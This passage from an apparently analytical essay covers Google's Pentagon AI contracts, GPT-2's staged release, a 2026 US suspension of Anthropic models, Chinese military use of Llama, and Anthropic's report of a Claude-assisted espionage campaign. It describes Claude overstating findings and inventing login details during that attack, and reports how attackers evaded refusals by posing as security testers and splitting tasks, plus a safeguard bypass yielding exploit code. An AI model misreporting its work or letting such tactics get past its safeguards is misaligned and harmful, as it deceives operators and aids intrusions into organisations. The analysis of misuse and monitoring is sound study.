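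Google dropped the exclusions weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, but about a year before the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept all lawful uses. This timing matters for judging Google's later claim that it had little choice. Google may have expected the pressure, or it may simply have wanted the business.

In July 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) announced an agreement with the Pentagon's AI office in fairly bland terms. The Intercept, a news site, later sued for the contract documents and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages on this contract and similar ones with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended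 uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". Google also agreed to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on advanced AI (The Intercept, 2026). Google's 2018 principles distinguished custom work from selling a general tool, and this contract was closer to custom work.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot service built on Gemini, and by March 2026 Google was providing AI agents for the Pentagon's three million staff. Both ran on unclassified networks.

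### The classified contract of April 2026

On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees demanded that Pichai reject a deal to put Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks, which the military uses for work such as planning missions and choosing targets. Over 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The deal amended Google's existing contract.

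The full text of Google's AI deal with the Pentagon is secret. Public knowledge of its terms comes mainly from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), though the Financial Times' own sources gave a similar account. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Both parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the system to watch Americans on a mass scale, or to run autonomous weapons or pick their targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

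*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said that the "should not" wording of the two limits puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract at least seemed to guarantee something about domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of it.

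The same experts say "lawful" use can also include what amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans, because US authorities can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to combine it.

Google also gave up most of the monitoring that hosting a model normally allows. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, and The Next Web points out that Google can't see what the military asks or what it does with the answers. The protesters had made the same argument before the signing. One organiser said in a statement that "classified workloads are by definition opaque" (L'Orient Today, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*), and the protesters concluded that Google should refuse all classified work for now.

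Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, defended the deal in a memo to staff. He wrote that Google had worked "proudly" with defence departments since its earliest days and that staying engaged would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". He mentioned earlier classified work on cybersecurity, translation and veterans' healthcare, and noted that every government could already use open-source AI for national security.

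That last point repeats the TensorFlow defence, but it is weaker this time because Google had given TensorFlow away, while Gemini is a hosted product that the Pentagon can get only from Google. The Pentagon would also have little need for the contract if free models were just as good.

Google did turn down one military project that year. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after passing an earlier stage. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg pointed to an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The distinction between general tools and custom work therefore seems to have lasted longer than the principles that contained it. Google would not build the controls for a drone swarm itself, but it would supply a general model to a customer who could use it for that or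 almost any other legal purpose.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried more about the precedent, because such terms would be hard to tighten later for more capable systems.

### Why the second protest failed

By early May about 1,000 people had signed the letter, compared with about 4,000 in 2018, and Google did not change its position. In June a Google director resigned over the contracts, saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *"Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass"*).

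Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, thinks employees have lost much of their leverage because companies have been laying people off and some managers believe AI may replace engineers. She also said Google learned from 2018, when staff had discovered Maven through an internal mailing list. The company later shut down many such lists and its internal social network. In 2026, some employees didn't know there was a contract to protest.

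Google was also no longer the only company whose refusal would have been noticed. In May the Pentagon, now called the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic had refused such terms and suffered serious consequences. Google was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic at the time.

Some outside groups hoped Congress would write safeguards into the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

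### Maven after Google

Palantir's version of the project, the Maven Smart System, combines drone footage, satellite images, radar and text on one screen so that commanders can more quickly find and track targets and decide what to do about them. A five-year contract in 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five US military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion.

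The system's biggest test so far has been the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield". Another official said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

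A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, compared with the 24 to 36 hours that the former Army officer described for a single target. People may have had longer than 86 seconds to check each one, since many worked at once and planners had presumably prepared much of the list beforehand. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will happen as a result.

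On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Several news organisations have cited US officials who confirmed American involvement, and the reported causes are outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, so outsiders can't yet say how much Maven contributed. If the intelligence was out of date, people might have chosen the wrong building even with a model that recognised objects perfectly.

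### Whether democracies can afford to abstain

The case for military AI rests on two claims. Hassabis and Manyika argue that authoritarian states won't hold back, so democracies' armies will fall behind if their best companies refuse to help them. The former Army officer argues that tired people watching grainy video already kill the wrong people, as when an airstrike in Syria killed 18 allied fighters. Software that tells a goatherd's staff from a rifle could prevent some of those deaths, so an engineer who refuses to help in order to avoid complicity may leave civilians in more danger.

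Militaries made deadly mistakes long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without any help from AI, killing 290 people.

There is little evidence so far that AI has spared civilians. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose in Somalia after the US military also introduced Maven there in December 2017, and found no sign that the software had reduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven increased the harm. The number of strikes it assisted is still secret, and harm could have risen because the military struck more often or under looser rules. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, offers a plausible explanation for the lack of benefit. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster. Armies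 could have tools that help prevent such deaths, but they "rarely ask" for them. Palantir has begun to stress civilian protection when selling its targeting software, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

Google's withdrawal from Maven doesn't seem to have weakened the United States much. Palantir took over and the programme grew enormously. Faster targeting also didn't bring victory in Iran. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces. Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with winning. The argument about democracies would be stronger if every capable company refused, or if the enemy had equally good AI.

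Google also used this argument to justify more than it supports. Even if democracies need military AI, it doesn't follow that a company must accept every lawful use, give up its veto and remove safeguards on request. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that Google could work with Western democracies, and compete with China, without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration. Google's principles had allowed a good deal of military work since 2018.

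The protesters' success in 2018 has the same weakness as the argument about democracies. If Palantir could replace Google so easily, Google's departure probably didn't save anyone from a strike either. The pledge that followed may have kept some Google engineers off weapons projects for seven years, which matters to those engineers. It would have mattered to people at risk of a strike only if it had still been in force when the Pentagon wanted something Google was reluctant to give. Google had deleted it by then, and no employee, customer or court had been in a position to object.

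Google might have protected more people by bargaining in 2017 than by leaving in 2019. In 2017 the Pentagon had few engineers of its own and badly needed outside ones. Google could have asked for a binding limit on targeting, or for an outside check on what happened after the software flagged a vehicle. The Pentagon might have refused, but refusing would have been much harder than in 2026, when it had seven other suppliers.

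## GPT-2 in 2019: withholding a model for fear of misuse

In February 2019, eight months after Google published its AI Principles, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. This safeguard was aimed at criminals and propagandists rather than armies. OpenAI then released larger and larger versions, and by the time it released the full model in November, two students had built and published their own copy.

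### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which the company found through links that Reddit users had rated well. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically to translate, summarise or answer questions, but it could do a little of each.

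GPT-2's output was unreliable. OpenAI admitted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. GPT-2 could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It was still a big improvement on earlier models, and could write a whole story about English-speaking unicorns. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible.

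OpenAI listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, producing abusive or fake social media posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. It also pointed out that anyone who fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews could make it write reviews with a chosen star rating.

OpenAI's leaders had anticipated holding back models, even though the laboratory had launched with a promise to encourage publication. Sutskever, who had written privately in 2016 that it was fine not to share the science, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement with six others. They included Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei, who had asked in a 2018 report on malicious use whether researchers should assess the risks of some results before publishing them. The seven also quoted the Charter's prediction that OpenAI would publish less.

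OpenAI was not sure that it was right to withhold GPT-2, and called the decision an experiment. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

### Releasing a model in steps

In May OpenAI named its method "staged release", and it ended up publishing four versions.

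| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

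(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI borrowed the idea from the way computer security researchers disclose flaws, as the 2018 report had suggested. A staged release gives defenders time to work on countermeasures before the strongest version comes out. Outside partners can study that version under a legal agreement while everyone else has a weaker one. The developer can also watch how people use the smaller versions, and stop the release if it sees abuse.

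OpenAI could halt the staged release at any point, but it couldn't take back weights it had already published or see how people used them, so it had to rely on outside evidence of abuse. When it decided on the May release, it considered evidence of actual use, experts' guesses about uses nobody could observe, and how soon others would publish something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train a similarly capable model.

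Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University tested whether people believed the text it generated, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use the model. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

### Credible text and imperfect detectors

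Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described the experiment in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on GPT-2, which they revised in November.

In an early Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist presumably would. In a later survey, people rated the text's credibility out of 10, giving the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

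OpenAI wrote that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model. That is reasonable, but it shows a weakness of releasing models in stages. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can find every step small, even if the steps add up to a large change. In August, OpenAI had released a language model and said in the same post that the research on credibility made it generally more cautious about releasing such models.

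Middlebury's terrorism researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 into models that could generate synthetic propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, though not that any group wanted to. The researchers found that automatic detectors did poorly on this text, but could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a machine to write it.

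OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to work on a real website. Suppose a site gets a million posts a day and a machine wrote 1% of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts. It would also flag 49,500 posts by real people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. At 99.9%, only about one in eleven would be. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgement and with data about who posted what. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and admitted that publishing its detector would help people learn to evade it.

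By November OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. This is weak evidence that the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and a competent spammer wouldn't disclose using GPT-2. OpenAI also did the search before releasing the strongest version, so the results gave little indication of how people would use that version.

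### Two students and $50,000 of computing

Soon after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. They had no earlier experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and collected their own set of web pages from Reddit links, as OpenAI had. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported that their model predicted text about as well as the original on most datasets.

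The students put the cost of training at about $50,000, the estimated value of the cloud computing time that Google provided. They added that slower methods would cost considerably less.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, and that they had shown it wasn't. They were right that copying it didn't take rare skill. But few fraudsters had $50,000 of computing time to spend on an unreliable text generator, and even fewer could borrow it from Google, as the students had. Once the students put their weights online, fraudsters could use the model without training their own. The release therefore helped fraudsters more than the difficulty of copying GPT-2 had ever hindered a determined government.

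Others had been willing to wait. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size version. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release its large model, and AI21 Labs published only a small one. A computer science undergraduate in Munich wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would put a full-size copy online on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to Solaiman and colleagues, he changed his mind. The delay worked for six months because most of a small field cooperated, and it ended because two people disagreed.

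Withholding GPT-2 could only have delayed access to such a model, because computing keeps getting cheaper. About five years later, Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware (*Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*).

### Publicity stunt or fire drill

Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* recounted how news coverage presented AI research as "too dangerous to release". The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, though it did not object to withholding the model as such. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

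OpenAI ended its announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. That proves little about its motives, since most laboratories advertise for staff when they have good results. But the complaint about publicity doesn't depend on bad faith, because a company that publicly worries about the power of its own product gets attention whether or not the worry is sincere.

The complaint that withholding GPT-2 hindered science is easier to check. OpenAI withheld the training data and code as well as the model, and it had given few details of how it cleaned the data. The Brown team tried several times to contact GPT-2's makers with questions, without success. Researchers were then adapting large language models to many other tasks, and most of them couldn't build on the strongest version. In 2023 people were still downloading OpenWebText, the students' substitute for the training data, almost 500,000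 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for releasing the model, but its author was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released it.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected comparisons with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a different reason for withholding the model. He said that if researchers ever built AGI, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because AI had none.

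Clark's argument holds up even if GPT-2 was fairly harmless, since practice is useful before there is a real danger. It also fits OpenAI's decision in the autumn to keep to its schedule after larger models had come out, so that others would have a complete staged release to learn from. The drawback is that people may take the next warning less seriously. In February, OpenAI had told the public that it was worried about malicious use, but hadn't made clear that withholding the model was largely practice.

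### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that such models did carry dangers, and that this was a reason for openness because researchers needed access to guard against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined whether this reasoning works outside computer security.

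Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes little difference to attackers who could have discovered the same thing alone or who can't use it. They say it most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the research but couldn't come up with it themselves. A scientific insight helps a skilled group that hadn't quite thought of it, code helps the less skilled, and trained weights help anyone who can't afford the training.

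They then ask what defenders gain from publication. It might alert them to a danger or help them find a remedy, but only if they didn't already know about it and a remedy exists that is cheap enough to spread. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every computer automatically. Flaws in door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher infuriated locksmiths by publishing a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building.

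GPT-2 looks more like the locks. Its text can deceive because people tend to assume that a person wrote what they are reading, and no update can fix that. OpenAI said that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online. But Shevlane and Dafoe point out that people who distrust everything also stop believing true reports.

Detectors might have made publication more useful to defenders than to attackers, and Grover's developers published their model partly for this reason. But attackers can use a detector to filter out the samples it would catch. When Grover's developers did this, the remaining samples were harder to detect, unless the detector was retrained on many of them. The defenders with the most to gain were large companies such as Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and could have trained their own models.

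The framework suggests that the weights were the right thing for OpenAI to withhold. A hostile state could probably have trained its own GPT-2 from the published paper, and someone with no technical skill couldn't have done much with the weights even if OpenAI had released them. The weights would have helped people in between, such as a small propaganda outfit with one programmer and no computing cluster. OpenAI's announcement had already warned defenders, who could get the model itself through a partnership.

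It is unclear how much withholding GPT-2 protected anyone, because its text was only somewhat useful to criminals who could write their own. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded only tentatively that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They also left out all benefits unrelated to security, such as new products and better science. For a model as weak as GPT-2, those benefits may well have mattered more than the effects on security.

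Shevlane and Dafoe also answer the Brown students' argument that someone else would have published anyway. They argue that if every researcher reasons this way, everything gets published, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a field of a few dozen laboratories that talk to one another, but it can't stop a laboratory that ignores it from publishing.

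### GPT-3 and the move to hosting

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model at the end of its staged release, and after that it couldn't cut off a spammer who used the model. In 2020 it offered GPT-2's much larger successor, GPT-3, only as a hosted service. This let OpenAI cut off spammers and charge for each request without ever having to publish the model.

Offering a hosted model before publishing its weights can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion this way, intending to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) concludes from this that developers need to guard against leaks during a staged release. She notes that serious research on a model's effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years, so 12 days would rarely be enough.

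Another weakness is that the developer chooses who gets early access, so an outside tester who publishes embarrassing results might not get the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose the early users. In 2026 the US government started to help choose them, but it was not neutral, because it was also a major customer and was in a legal fight with one of the developers.

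### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order mostly about hacking. Officials were to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and to choose those partners with the government. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

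Early access for defenders makes more sense for a model that finds security holes than it did for GPT-2, because the first users can fix the holes and distribute patches quickly. These trusted partners could include companies that run power grids or banks. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, this kind of knowledge is the most likely to favour defence, as long as defenders get it first and use the time to fix the holes.

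### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic was already limiting who could use some of its models. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern, according to the company statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

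The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. A senior official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

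Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But if its tests were sound, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers, who could have got the same help from models that stayed online. It also took a useful tool away from everyone else, including the security staff using Mythos 5. The government may have worried more about what a better bypass would unlock than about this one, which would be a stronger reason to act.

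The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government substantial computing power for tests and earlier access to future models. It also proposed a standard for judging how serious such bypasses are. One of its four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, which resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question of what attackers could have got anyway.

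### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of trusted partners, and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it did not believe such limits should become the long-term default, because they kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. The Commerce Department's AI centre tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government cleared a wider launch in July, according to Quartz (2026), which called the arrangement a "government-curated access list".

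Fortune noted that OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. It is hard to know how free the choice was, since the government had just taken a competitor's best models offline. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the voluntary programme had in practice become a requirement to get approval. Lawyers writing for Just Security pointed out that the administration couldn't lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress. They expected the courts to block any attempt, though there is nothing for courts to block when a company agrees to a request.

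By 2024, Clark had become wary of this kind of power. He still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation, which he had helped write, that governments monitor AI more systematically. But he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, and said that governments rarely give back powers they have received (Willison, 2024). Two years later, the government used its powers on Anthropic, which Clark had co-founded.

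According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. So outsiders can't check how officials decide which companies get a new model first.

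## Misuse after release: Llama in Chinese military research, Claude in an espionage campaign

A developer's options for dealing with misuse after a release depend mainly on whose computers the model runs on. In 2024 journalists reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama for military use, which Meta's licence forbade. Meta could object but had no way to stop them. In 2025 Anthropic found that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state was using Claude, its hosted model, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic banned the group's accounts, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

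### A military chatbot built on Llama

Six Chinese researchers built a chatbot called ChatBIT from an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers fine-tuned Llama on records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions. They planned to explore using ChatBIT for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

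The evidence that ChatBIT worked well is thin. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that its developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama. ChatBIT scored higher on two standard measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. Cheung concluded that ChatBIT appears to be powerful. However, a model trained on military dialogue ought to beat a general one at military questions, and a wrong answer can score well on these measures if it shares most of its words with the right one.

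Vicuna had reportedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, and Tom's Hardware attributed that figure to ChatBIT itself in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model*. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and ChatBIT's developers didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. They had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (fragments of words) used to train most such models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the attraction of starting from Llama is that Meta had already trained it on language, so the researchers didn't have to teach ChatBIT language from scratch.

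ChatBIT was one of several cases. Researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help train jamming strategies for air combat and reported 25–31% better scores in a simulation. A team at the arms maker NORINCO explored using it to run simulated forces, and police researchers studied Llama for sorting reports and predicting where officers would be needed.

### A clause Meta could not enforce

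Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's acceptable use policy. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta also said an outdated version of Llama hardly mattered when China was spending so much on its own AI.

Meta would have struggled to enforce the clause, and Cheung called the company's restrictions "paper tigers". Meta couldn't see what people did with their downloaded copies, and this case became public only because the researchers published papers. Once it knew, Meta would have needed a court willing to order a Chinese military academy to stop, which is hard to imagine. Even if Meta had won, the academy would still have had its copy of the weights.

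The same licence requires any service with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for a separate licence. This condition looks much easier to enforce, because so few companies are that large that Meta could easily identify an offender and sue it. The military clause could similarly restrain an American defence contractor with a legal department, so it may have done more to keep Llama away from the US military than from China's.

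On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US national security work. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the licence still ruled out military applications, and that Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, had used the phrase "open source" 13 times in his post. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of the term, doesn't count Llama as open source, partly because Meta restricts its use.

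The timing suggests that Meta was responding to the news about ChatBIT, which had come out only a weekend earlier, but arrangements with government agencies usually take longer than that. Whatever the reason, Meta had gone from prohibiting all military use of Llama to allowing it for some armies, and it could keep the others from using the model only if they respected its licence.

In 2026 Chinese military researchers have little need for an old American model, because Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have all published open-weight models. A propaganda operation linked to the Chinese police ran models on its own computers, "especially Chinese ones", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). This supports Meta's point that Llama matters little to China, but it also means a stricter American licence would achieve even less now than in 2024.

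### Claude as a burglar's assistant

Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

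By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the decisions at three main points:

1. whether to go from scouting a network to attacking it
2. whether to use stolen login details to get further in
3. which data to take and keep.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The person's share of the time was only about 4%, so the headline figure depends on how you count effort. Anthropic said it had analysed the pace, number and pattern of requests, but it didn't publish the calculation.

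Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle has since become smaller, given that AI agents hacked into companies in 2026 without any criminal directing them.

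Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around that by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and by dividing the job into tasks that each looked legitimate. Real security testers ask for such things too, and Claude had little more than the customer's word to tell them apart from attackers. If it refused all such requests, it would be much less useful to defenders.

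Anthropic eventually detected the attack through its monitoring. Over the next ten days, it investigated the attack's extent, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. Meta could have done none of this about ChatBIT. But Anthropic's bans came too late for the organisations the group had already broken into, and the group may have passed its access to other teams.

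### Too little evidence

Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence. The company named no victims and didn't explain why it blamed the Chinese state. It also left out technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could have searched for on their own networks.

It is reasonable to withhold the victims' names, and also how investigators identified the group, since that could help it hide next time. Leaving out all the technical traces is harder to justify, because Anthropic said it was publishing the case to help others strengthen their defences. The company also had something to gain from the story. It argued that Claude's usefulness to attackers made it crucial for defence too, and said its own investigators had relied on Claude. But the case was an unlikely choice for advertising, since it showed that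 spies had used Claude to steal from other companies.

Anthropic has since become more open. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists websites, accounts or other traces for many of its cases. An outsider can confirm, for example, that a fake news site exists. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because only Anthropic can see the conversations that it says connect the site to Claude.

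### How a host finds and bans users

Hosts use safety classifiers to block some misuse immediately and flag other cases for investigation. Investigators also look for signs unrelated to the content, such as many accounts connecting through the same relay service. Anthropic can require a suspicious user to prove their identity and ban anyone who fails. When it links several accounts to one organisation, it bans them together, adds the pattern to its detection systems and shares its findings with other companies.

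Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so it can ban users there because of their location, without having to show that they were doing harm. This helps with dual-use work, where harm is often hard to prove. In 2026 Anthropic used the location restriction to ban a researcher whose database of animal venoms could have helped develop either painkillers or paralysing agents.

The classifiers can work well within a narrow area. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but all of them went to weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.

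Other safeguards were less reliable. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but was less consistent when he split the work into smaller tasks. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to "control".

Privacy protections can also make misuse harder to detect. Some business customers use a service whose host keeps no record of their conversations. This makes sense for a hospital or a law firm, but one reseller used it to hide requests made by virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude.

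### What the companies caught in 2026

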